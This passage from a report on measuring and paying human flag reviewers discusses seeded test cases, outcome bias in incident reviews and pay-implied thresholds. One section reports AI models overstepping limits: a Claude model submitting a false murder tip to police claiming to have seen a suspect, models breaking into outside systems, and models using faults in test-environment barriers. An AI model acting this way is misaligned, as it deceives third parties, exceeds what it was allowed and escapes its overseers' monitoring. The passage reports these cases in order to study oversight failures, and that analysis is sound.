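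The US agency that runs airport screening sends screeners to remedial training if their score falls below a target in a single month, according to GAO. Screeners in the European study saw about 58 seeded images a month. Under Buser and colleagues' formula, a monthly score based on that many images would have a reliability of only about 0.5, so about half of the variation in scores between screeners would be due to chance. A rolling six-month score would be fairer but slower to show that someone had started to struggle.

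### Re-reading a random sample of dismissals

Seeds show how reviewers handle cases the team already knows about. To find unexpected misses, a second reader has to re-read a random sample of real dismissals. As with unflagged items, most of this reading finds nothing. If 1% of dismissals are wrong, about 5% of random samples of 300 will contain no misses, so finding none in a sample that size shows only that the true share is probably below 1%.

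Checking a sample of dismissals may give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's miss rate. In the queue of 10,000 flags, the reviewer escalated 600 and caught 60 real cases. Suppose a second reader checks 940 of the 9,400 dismissals and finds four misses. That is a tenth of the dismissals, so the estimate is 40 misses in total and a miss rate of 40%. But finding four would be plausible if the true total were anywhere from about 11 to 102, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 15% to 63%.

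Sampling can be more efficient if the second reader checks more of the dismissals that are likely to be misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that samples risky and widely seen content more often, then weights the results to keep the overall estimate unbiased. Suppose 36 of the 40 misses in the example are among the 1,000 dismissals the model scored highest. If the second reader splits the 940 checks equally between those 1,000 and the other 8,400, the typical error in the estimate falls from about 19 misses to about 10. The lower-scored group still needs checking, since each miss found there counts as about 18 in the estimate.

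Re-reading decisions measures errors but doesn't necessarily reduce them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft decisions for quality review. A study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

### Second reviewers and expert panels

In independent double review, two people judge the same flag without seeing each other's decision. Their disagreements help identify hard flags and unclear rules, but their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. One method uses the overlap between their findings to estimate how many cases both missed. If one reviewer finds 60 real cases, the other finds 50, and 40 are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75. Together they found 70, so five would remain. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are unrelated, but both will tend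 to overlook the same subtle cases, so the number they missed is probably higher. Agarwal and colleagues reject using this method to combine audits with appeals for much the same reason.

Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can increase misses. If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of real cases, their majority vote misses about 22%, but if each misses 60%, it misses about 65%. Epping and colleagues found this effect with students who classified blood cells when only 10% were cancerous. Individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes of seven people missed more.

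Asking reviewers for probabilities preserves more information than asking for yes-or-no votes. In the field experiment, a majority of nine yes-or-no votes missed about 28% of the cancerous cells when known-answer images matched the 20% base rate. The researchers also asked people how likely each cell was to be cancerous, and used the known answers to correct first each person's estimates and then the group's average. The group's average had been far too low. About three quarters of the images it rated between 29% and 43% were cancerous. After both corrections, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Correcting only the individuals' estimates made the results worse, so a team that tries this needs to check the group's average too.

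Expert panels are most useful for settling the answers to seeded cases and disputed flags. In the blood cell experiments, three specialists classified the images. What counts as a threat or an insult is less certain, and it matters who is on the panel. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), reviewers chosen to resemble Reddit's users protected women less from posts the women found toxic than reviewers from the general population did. The gap was 4.5 points with a single reviewer and 4.7 with a majority vote of 20. A panel of a team's own senior staff can also share the team's misreading of a rule, so at least one member should come from outside.

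Besides measuring reviewers' errors, double review lets the second person catch a miss before it does harm. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve on double screening. A small team that handles very serious flags may do better to pay a second person to read each one than to build a large set of test cases.

### Later events and comparisons between reviewers

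Sometimes later events show whether a reviewer was right. Payment disputes are common enough to measure a team's errors, and perhaps one reviewer's. Violence is far too rare for this, and its absence proves little. If the police visit someone who then harms nobody, the person may have been harmless, or the visit may have stopped them.

Teams can learn more from events if they assign flags to reviewers at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that a case's answer may stay hidden under one decision-maker when it would have come to light under another. If two reviewers receive random shares of the same queue, their flags should include real cases at about the same rate. Suppose investigators confirm eight real cases per 1,000 flags from one reviewer and five from the other. If the gap isn't due to chance, the second reviewer is missing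 at least three per 1,000. The comparison doesn't show how many real cases both reviewers miss, and it fails if the lead gives the hardest flags to the best reviewer.

### What to measure per person and what per team

How quickly reviewers work largely determines which measures are feasible. Content moderators process 600 to 800 items a day, according to a report cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). Someone who reads long chats might manage 40. The table uses 700 posts and 40 chats a day, and assumes three seeded real cases per 100 flags. The last row counts the re-reader's time.

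| Measure | Cases needed | Posts (700 a day) | Chats (40 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's false alarm rate, if about 5%, to within 1 point | 2,000 flags | 3 days | 10 weeks |
| One reviewer's miss rate on seeds, if about 10%, to within about 4 points | 200 seeds | 2 weeks | 8 months |
| A good chance (80%) of detecting that one reviewer finds 5 real cases per 1,000 flags and another finds 8 | 11,000 flags each | 3 weeks | 13 months |
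| A good chance (80%) of detecting that wrong dismissals have doubled from 1% to 2% | 2,300 re-read dismissals in each period | 3 days | 12 weeks |

A team can fairly measure false alarms and misses for each moderator of short posts about once a quarter. It should estimate the miss rate from seeds, which are posts with known answers mixed into the queue, and publish the uncertainty interval beside the score.

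A quarterly false alarm rate is reasonable for chat reviewers where investigations settle the answer. Each reviewer sees only about 75 seeds a quarter, which is too few for a reliable individual miss rate. Ten reviewers together would see about 750, enough to calculate a team miss rate and compare two or three types of flag. If one reviewer misses two seeds in 20, that should lead to a conversation about those two chats rather than a rating.

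In both settings, random re-reading should measure the team rather than each reviewer, since few teams could do thousands of re-reads per person. For the rarest and most serious flags, a team may need a year of results. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches from a game that simulated airport screening and found that players were very poor at finding the rarest items. No reviewer will see enough genuine threats of mass violence to calculate their personal miss rate, so for those flags a team has to rely on realistic seeds, a second reader and a check of how carefully each reviewer read the chat.

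## Judging a reviewer's decision after an incident

Seeded cases and random samples show how a reviewer usually decides. After a serious harm, though, an organisation has to judge a single decision when the outcome is already known. People who know the outcome judge the same decision differently from people who don't, even when they believe they are ignoring the outcome. An incident review therefore works best if the judges don't learn the outcome until they have written down their verdicts.

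### How the outcome changes the verdict

Outcome bias means judging a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even though it was sound given what was known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, measured it in five experiments with students. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

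Each student rated both versions of seven such cases, placed well apart in the questionnaire. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account, seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight thought they had ignored it, but all four showed the bias in their ratings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

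A bad outcome also lowers trust in the person who decided. In another of the 1988 experiments, 111 students read about a classmate who drew cards for them both, where a red card won each of them $20. In one version, the classmate drew first from a mystery deck of unknown mix and then from an ordinary deck, and either won both times or lost both times. Of the 29 students who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. But the classmate who lost had made the better choices, because switching away from the mystery deck makes more sense after a loss than after a win.

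One of Baron and Hershey's cases resembles a dismissed flag. A woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance was at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a positive result for 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would have raised her chance to only about 17%, so the test could not change the decision. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave a doctor who skipped the test −1.0 if the woman was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. They gave 11.2 to a doctor who ordered the useless test, got a negative result and missed the cancer. In a later experiment the outcome made almost no difference to the rating for skipping the test, but students still much preferred the doctor who ordered it. After an incident, a reviewer who closed a flag quickly for a good reason may likewise look worse than one who added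 a pointless check.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was, makes matters worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a situation had ended and asked what probability others, unaware of the ending, would have given it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities given by people who did not know the ending. Suppose a reviewer put a chat's chance of being a real threat at 5% and correctly dismissed it because the organisation's threshold was 7%. An investigator who has seen the news may sincerely think the chance was 20%, and will then conclude that the reviewer broke the rule. Baron and Hershey told their students the probabilities to avoid hindsight bias, so people who judge real incidents may have both biases at once.

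### What an outcome can fairly tell a judge

Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad outcome as a clue that something went wrong in the decision.

Harm after a dismissed flag is a clue that the reviewer was careless, and an invented example shows how strong a clue it might be. Suppose reviewers dismiss 1,000 flags of a serious type. They read 950 carefully, and 2% of those still lead to harm. They overlook something in the other 50, and 20% of those lead to harm. That makes 19 harms after careful readings and 10 after careless ones. The chance that a given reviewer was careless is 5% before anyone knows the outcome and 10 in 29, or about a third, after harm. That justifies opening a review, but the review should clear the reviewer in about two cases out of three.

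### Auditors who follow up a warning and find nothing

Financial auditors do similar work to flag reviewers. They notice figures that don't fit together and decide whether to investigate, which takes time and can annoy the client. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel and colleagues (2019) asked 89 experienced auditors to evaluate Sam, a fictional junior auditor. Sam had noticed that a division's revenue grew by 7% while its workforce and production space each shrank by about 20%. He did extra tests and went well over his time budget. Half of the auditors read that the division had simply moved work overseas. The others read that it had also booked revenue too early, a serious misstatement.

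Sam's evidence and actions were the same in both versions. On a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 means that he met expectations, he scored 1.65 if he found nothing and 3.26 if he found the misstatement. Both ratings are above expectations, but they differ by nearly one standard deviation. In a 2016 study of 96 auditors, Brazel and other colleagues used almost the same design and found ratings of 1.69 and 3.18. When Sam found nothing, the auditors saw less benefit in his investigation, regarded more of it as lost time, and rated him lower as a result.

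The researchers had little success in shrinking the gap. In the 2019 study, half the auditors saw a note in the budget file explaining which inconsistency Sam had found and why professional standards required more tests. The note raised his score only from 1.63 to 1.67 when the investigation found nothing. In the 2016 study, it made little difference whether Sam had consulted his supervisor beforehand. Written reasons may still protect a reviewer from other accusations, but they don't stop a supervisor who knows the result from being influenced by it.

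A reviewer should not be faulted for an investigation that finds nothing if the evidence at the time passed the threshold. If a miss is 13 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a one in 14 chance of a real problem, so 13 of every 14 investigations opened right at the threshold will find nothing. A lead who marks reviewers down for these is in effect telling them to ignore the threshold.

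Praising the reviewer instead may not work either. In three experiments, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that rewarding auditors for well-grounded doubt that turned up nothing could make them less sceptical on later tasks (*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*). They became less sensitive to warning signs and less willing to report severe ones to their managers. According to the abstract published by North Carolina State University (2021), auditors saw the reward as an unexpectedly good result and then avoided risk so as not to spoil it. But auditors whose supervisor consistently rewarded such doubt became more sceptical. So a lead may do harm by congratulating one reviewer after a dramatic false alarm, but treating every well-founded escalation alike, whatever it finds, probably helps.

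Unlike auditors, who mostly face criticism for looking too hard, reviewers of violent chats face it for not looking hard enough. The 2019 study didn't cover an auditor who saw a warning sign and ignored it, so it can't show how harshly supervisors would judge a miss.

### An incident review, step by step

The auditors' results suggest that explanations won't remove outcome bias, and Baron and Hershey conclude that understanding it isn't enough either. They recommend reanalysing a bad result from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) gives its staff similar advice for case reviews. A team can go further and hide the outcome:

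1. Someone who will not judge the case saves everything the reviewer could see: the item, the model's score, the rule in force, the reviewer's notes and the length of the queue that day. Nothing that came to light later goes in. For Tumbler Ridge, the file would include the chats from the first account but not those from the second.
2. The same person adds perhaps a dozen similar flags, including dismissed ones that apparently ended well and escalated ones that proved harmless. They remove names and the original decisions.
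3. Three or more judges read the whole set separately, without knowing which flag led to the incident. For each flag they write down how likely it is to be real and what the rule required.
4. The team compares the incident with the other flags. If the judges put its chance of being real at 4% and put similar flags between 2% and 9%, the reviewer closed an ordinary-looking flag. If they put it at 30%, the reviewer probably misread it.
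5. The judges learn the outcome. They can add comments but not change their answers.
6. The team decides what to fix, and records the reasons.

The judges should give probabilities because the mix of cases in the set can shift their threshold, as seeded cases do for reviewers. They also have more time than the original reviewer had, and they know that one of the flags matters. To allow for these differences, the team can put the same flag in the normal queues of a few ordinary reviewers.

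Some cases are so famous that judges would recognize them and know the outcome. The team can change details such as the town and the user's age, or choose judges who haven't followed the news. If that fails, judges who know the outcome can write out the best case for the opposite decision before judging, though I expect this to help less than hiding the outcome.

### Whose fault it was

If the judges agree that the reviewer's decision was wrong, the reviewer may still not be to blame. The table lists the main possibilities, and an incident can involve several.

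| Where the fault lies | What points to it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The judges think the flag was serious, but the rule told them to dismiss it | The criterion or its threshold |
| Tool | The screen hid part of the conversation, or the score was misleading | The model or the screen |
| Workload | The judges spot the warning sign, but other reviewers at normal speed don't | Staffing, or the number of flags |
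| Person | Other reviewers at normal speed spot it, and the log shows that this one skipped part of the conversation | Training or supervision, or discipline if it was deliberate |
| Nowhere | The judges would also have dismissed the flag, under a sensible rule | Nothing, except the estimate of how often such flags are real |

The order of an investigation matters because an investigator who starts with the reviewer will usually find something the reviewer could have done differently. When different reviewers repeatedly make the same type of error, that suggests a problem with the rule, the tool or the workload.

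### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A recent incident shows how an organisation can fail without any reviewer making a mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models did things they should not have done on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page had not described a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

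An Anthropic AI model sent a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder on 18 July, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The published accounts don't mention any reviewer who saw the action and let it pass, so it counts here as an unflagged case. The rule was partly at fault, because Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The monitoring was also at fault, since nothing brought the action to a person's attention for ten weeks. Stricter accountability for reviewers would not have changed the rule or the monitoring.

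The tip did little harm because the police website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives, so Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. That judgement concerns the outcome, and the same tip might have taken detectives days of work if the filter had let it through. The police similarly said that their safeguards did not make the incident less serious. The good outcome also doesn't prove that the filter is good. The police have not explained why it marked the tip as spam, but the model had left the name and contact fields blank, and a filter that rejects all tips with those fields blank would also reject genuine ones from frightened witnesses.

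Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also tested new protective measures on the reported cases, and the measures blocked every one. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they work, because the company already knew about those cases. A better test would use cases that the people who built the measures had never seen.

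An incident should also prompt a search for others like it, and the first search may not be enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 records of its models' work after incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The scan missed a set of records that turned out to contain a fourth break-in. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

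### Near misses and reporting without blame

A near miss is an error that does no harm, either because someone catches it in time or by luck. A reviewer might close a real threat that a colleague reopens an hour later, or a lead might stop a needless police referral just before it goes out. Near misses come from the same rules, tools and workloads as disasters but are much more common, so a team can learn from them sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that it searched recent evaluations and found several faults in the barriers around its test environments, which models had used without compromising any outside system.

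Often only the person who made the error knows about a near miss. A reviewer who realises on the way home that they closed the wrong chat may still be able to prevent the harm by reporting it that evening. If the report will go into their appraisal, they have a reason to wait and hope that no harm follows.

One way aviation has dealt with this problem is through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976 for the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report errors and hazards, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally waives fines and licence suspensions for people who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common errors are, and nobody can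 say exactly how many accidents the system has prevented.

Hospital research gives another reason not to read much into such counts. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, compared nursing teams in two hospitals and expected the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors. They had more recorded errors, which she attributed to their members being more willing to talk about mistakes. An observer who didn't know the error counts also found those teams more open. She studied only eight teams, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, if reported errors rise after a review team stops punishing them, the lead should check random samples and seeded cases before concluding that decisions have got worse.

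Critics object that reporting without blame excuses negligence, and this is true of some schemes. A reviewer who closes flags without reading them could occasionally report one and claim protection. The aviation system avoids this by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. A review team could similarly protect honest reports of errors while still acting on what it finds independently in its logs. It could also refuse protection to anyone who reports an error only after learning that someone else has found it.

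Companies need to report incidents publicly as well as confidentially. According to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026), the White House now requires companies to disclose incidents like that one. People outside the company, such as the Philadelphia police, need to know quickly when an incident has affected them, but they don't need the name of the employee who reported it.

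## Setting targets and pay

Pay and targets affect every decision a reviewer makes, while an incident review deals with only one. Every pay rule implies a threshold for escalating, even if nobody chose that threshold. In experiments, financial incentives have often changed people's thresholds but seldom improved their judgement.

### The threshold that a pay rule implies

Suppose a team bases reviewers' pay on points, adding 1 for each confirmed escalation and deducting 1 for each false alarm. If a flag has probability p of being real, escalating it earns p − (1 − p) points on average, and dismissing it earns nothing. Reviewers gain from escalating only when p is above 50%. That threshold suits an organisation only if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. If a miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the right threshold is 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. To set that threshold, the team has to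 add 20 points for each confirmed escalation and deduct 1 for each false alarm.

The payoffs strongly affect how much harm a reviewer's errors do. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.68, like reviewers A and B, checks 1,000 flags, 100 of them real, and picks the threshold that earns the most. With +1 for each real case caught and −1 for each false alarm, the reviewer misses 68 real cases and raises 14 false alarms. With +20 and −1, the reviewer misses about 9 and raises about 322. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the errors under the first rule do as much harm as about 1,370 false alarms, compared with about 510 under the second.

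A pay rule can attach a different amount to each of four results, and *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* sets out the expected reward from all four. Call the pay for a confirmed escalation H, for a miss M, for a false alarm F and for a correct dismissal D. Escalating pays when p is above

(D − F) / [(D − F) + (H − M)]

Only the two differences matter, as in the formula for the best threshold in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*. The table shows the result for some plausible rules.

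| Pay rule | Escalating pays when the chance of a real case is above |
|---|---|
| +1 for a confirmed escalation, −1 for a false alarm | 50% |
| +1 for any correct decision, nothing for an error | 50% |
| +20 for a confirmed escalation, −1 for a false alarm | 4.8% |
| The same, plus 1 for each correct dismissal | 9.1% |
| +1 for a confirmed escalation, no penalties | 0% (escalate everything) |
| −1 for a false alarm, nothing else | 100% (dismiss everything) |

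An ordinary accuracy bonus is the second rule in the table. Adding a small reward for correct dismissals to the +20 rule nearly doubles the threshold.

A team could also keep +1 and −1 and deduct 19 points for each miss. That gives the 5% threshold if every miss is found. If only one miss in 20 is found, the deduction has to be 380 points, and a reviewer's pay would then depend mostly on which of their misses happened to be found. Rewarding confirmed escalations avoids this, but it requires investigators who can confirm them. If they can confirm only half of the real cases and reviewers earn nothing for the rest, +20 works like +10 and the threshold rises to about 9%.

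Even a scoring rule with the right threshold can reward reviewers who don't read the flags. If 100 of 1,000 flags are real, and a reviewer gains 20 points for escalating a real flag and loses 1 for escalating a false one, escalating everything unread earns 2,000 points and loses 900, for a total of 1,100. The careful reviewer in the example earns about 1,490, only about 390 more. The team can subtract what blind escalation would have earned, which rewards only the gain from reading and doesn't change the threshold.

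### What a speed target does

A target of 400 items in an eight-hour shift leaves 72 seconds for each. This favors closing flags over escalating them, because escalating usually requires more writing. Suppose an escalation takes six minutes, the time allotted to five items. A reviewer who escalates 40 of the 400 spends four hours doing so and has 40 seconds for each of the others. One who escalates 80 uses up the whole shift and can't open the remaining 320. The quota therefore limits escalations to well under 20% of flags, whatever the flags contain. The careful reviewer in the example escalated 41%.

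Pay per item has the same effect. Suppose a reviewer earns 30 cents an item and needs one minute to dismiss a flag and five to escalate it. Each escalation takes four extra minutes, in which the reviewer could have earned $1.20 by dismissing four other flags. If the team adds $2 for a confirmed escalation and deducts 10 cents for a false alarm, the ratio is still 20 to 1, and escalating seems worthwhile whenever the chance of confirmation is above 5%. With the lost time included, the reviewer earns more by escalating only when that chance is above 62%.

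Hourly pay without a quota removes this problem. If a team must count items, it can count each escalation as the number of items that usually take the same time, here five. This brings the threshold back to 5%.

Time also affects whether people check the AI's answer at all. *When Thinking Pays Off* models a person who can accept an AI's answer or put in the effort to work out their own. If they earn 6 pence for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort, working out the answer is worthwhile only if they are at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right than the AI. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 64% of the time. People in this model know exactly how accurate the AI is, so they defer because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort, not because they trust the AI too much.

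### When part of the work cannot be measured

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard argument about paying for work that is only partly measurable. Most jobs combine several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Workers have limited time and attention, so tying pay strongly to the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. In a review team, it is easy to count closed flags but hard to see whether a reviewer went back to read last week's messages before closing one.

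If one task can't be measured at all, their result for the best bonus on the measured task comes down to

bonus rate = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + N)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more minute on the measured task and on the other task, and k is how many minutes the second task loses for each minute added to the first. N grows with the amount of luck in the measure and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. If a minute of careful reading is worth twice as much as a minute of closing flags, and each extra minute of closing flags takes half a minute from reading, the bonus should be 1 − ½ × 2, which is zero. If reading is worth more than that, any bonus for closing flags does harm.

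This argument for weak incentives has limits. It assumes that people do a fair amount of careful work for a fixed salary, out of pride or habit or because they like the job. Where they don't, they put in little effort for fixed pay. The two tasks can also complement each other, in which case k is negative and a bonus on one improves both. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, so that some people do the measurable work under strong incentives and others do the rest for a salary. A company that reviews both card payments and threats could pay partly by results for payments but should hesitate to do so for threats.

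### Payoffs that change the threshold

Several experiments support the idea that people respond to the relative penalties for false alarms and misses. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) asked people to spot a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often it appeared, the reward for finding it and the penalty for missing it. Higher rewards for detection offset the usual tendency to miss rare targets. A model that assumes people maximise their reward accurately predicted detection rates in every condition, and people quickly learned the best strategy. The researchers suggest that hospitals or airports could design rewards to get the detection rate they want.

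Paying reviewers more for catching rare targets may reduce misses, but it probably won't fully offset the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites two other studies with contradictory findings. In each of its own experiments, 36 people searched for three possible targets under a time limit and collected points towards a £25 lottery. Giving more points for the rarer targets led to faster answers and fewer misses than giving equal points for all three. However, how often a target appeared affected performance more than how many points it was worth. The rewards were tiny, so larger sums might have changed that.

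People also seem to stop short of the threshold that would earn them the most. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked 319 people to judge which of two squares contained more dots. A correct answer normally earned 1 point, but on some trials one side earned 3. To earn the most points on those trials, people should have picked the 1-point side only when they were at least 75% sure of it. They shifted in that direction, but not far enough. They shifted further when a message told them that one side was three times as likely to be right, although both messages call for the same shift. Unequal rewards also came with a small drop in d′. A team that pays 20 to 1 should therefore expect a threshold above 5% and measure the actual value.

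Feedback can shift the threshold without financial incentives. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 60 people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%, a made-up figure. This group missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, but its d′ was no better. People who read that they were doing better than average performed like those without feedback. A league table of misses could have the same effect on a review team as the negative feedback did.

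In a second experiment, the researchers gave people made-up bad results for both misses and false alarms, hoping they would reduce both. False alarms rose and misses didn't fall. In a later experiment, emphasising the medical importance of the task reduced misses. Asking people to sign a pledge to do their best helped with a letter search but not with mammograms. Explaining the possible consequences of a missed threat to reviewers takes little effort, but the team should check afterwards whether false alarms have risen.

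### Bonuses that did not improve judgement

An accuracy bonus meant to make people think harder may not make them more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online raters to decide whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right over six or more ratings. On the sentences that a fact-checking model was least sure of, raters who worked alone were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be chance. Raters who saw the model's evidence were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it.

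With the bonus, raters took longer, and those working alone did better on the sentences that the model got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without it), although that difference was only just significant. The bonus did not stop raters from relying too much on the model when they could see its reasoning and verdict. Practice seems to have helped far more than the bonus. When the same pool of raters came back for a later round, those working alone were right 74.1% of the time on those sentences, though less able raters may have been less likely to return.

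The form of the bonus may be partly to blame. Someone who is right 68% of the time has about a 38% chance of reaching an 80% cut-off over six ratings, but only about a 7% chance over 36. A cut-off like this rewards luck, especially over few ratings, and gives people far below it little reason to try. A bonus that rises steadily with accuracy avoids the sudden cut-off.

Paying for good process did no better in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In the first study, 192 people answered hard questions on law, medicine and an invented language after questioning an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of them knew they could earn an extra £6 if their way of questioning was useful. To judge this, the researchers had a model imitate each person's questioning on 72 new questions and checked whether its accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points. Knowing about the bonus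 had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on how far they moved towards the AI's answer.

No participant earned the reward, though the best one's method raised the model's accuracy to 84.9%, just short of the target. Participants couldn't see whether their questioning was working, and the reward depended on what a machine would later do with it. Reviewers are in much the same position when their process score comes from a formula they can't follow.

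Recchia and colleagues' second study allows a rough comparison between flat pay and payment by results. The first wave of 67 participants earned $17.50 per question, and the second wave of 39 could earn another $15 for each correct answer. In the groups that saw the AI's answer without further help, accuracy was 74% in both waves, close to the AI's own 75%. The researchers also changed the instructions between waves, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised test. Still, if participants had been holding back effort, nearly doubling the pay for a correct answer should have improved their results.

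These results fit an explanation in *When Thinking Pays Off*, which draws on research on online work. In that research, performance pay improves quality only in tasks where more effort produces better work. Reviewers can change their threshold at will, so money affects it quickly, but they can't get better at recognising a sincere threat just by deciding to. Money may still help when the problem is that reviewers don't open the conversation.

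*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 experiments on people and AI that used online workers. Of these, 47 described both base pay and a bonus, and 41 described only base pay. Most researchers gave no reason for the amount they paid. Few varied the pay, so few can show how it affects people's reliance on a model.

### Paying people to disagree with the AI

If checking doesn't pay, a team could add a bonus for it. *When Thinking Pays Off* tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 blurred images with an AI's help. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and could accept it or choose their own. All three pay schemes had the same maximum:

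- Standard: 6 pence for each correct answer.
- Flat bonus: 3 pence for each correct answer, and another 3 if the person had chosen it themselves.
- Targeted bonus: 3 pence for each correct answer, and another 6 if the person had chosen it themselves and the AI had low confidence.

| | Standard | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose "solve it myself", then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
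| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images that people usually judge better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses changed people's behavior, and many earned the money by clicking "solve it myself" and then copying the AI's answer. Some said so in their comments. The targeted bonus also increased mental strain, and people completed fewer images.

The reported statistical significance of the small differences in overall accuracy is doubtful. Accuracy under the targeted bonus and under standard pay differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which a comparison of two groups of 60 people can't normally detect. The gain of about 7 points on the images where people beat the AI is more promising but also needs repeating. The large changes in behaviour are much better supported, so the clearest lesson is that people show whichever signs of independence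 they are paid for.

For flag review, this is a reason not to pay reviewers for overruling the model. It also suggests that any extra effort should go to the flags where the model is unsure. A team can do this without a bonus by allowing more time for those flags.

### Targets and pay in content moderation

Moderators who process 600 to 800 items a day, the range given earlier, have 36 to 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Many are also scored on accuracy. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported in The Verge that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix had a target of 95%. Each week Facebook picked 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions for a second employee to check. A moderator whose true accuracy was exactly 95% would fall below the target in about half of all weeks by chance. The score also counted every disagreement with the checker equally, so moderators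 could raise their scores by guessing what the checker would decide.

Some moderators depend heavily on such scores for their income. In April 2025 the Guardian reported that moderators in Ghana who reviewed Meta's content for a contractor had a base wage of about 1,300 cedis (£64) a month, which performance bonuses could raise to about 4,900 cedis (£243). On those figures, nearly three quarters of the top wage depended on performance. Teleperformance, the contractor's parent company, said that moderators earned many times the minimum wage including allowances, and that the allowances did not depend on performance. The same year UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, called on technology companies to end unrealistic quotas and limit moderators' exposure to traumatic material.

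A fixed quota may become harder to meet because AI is taking over the easier reviews. If last year's queue was full of obvious spam, a quota based on it would leave reviewers too little time for this year's harder cases.

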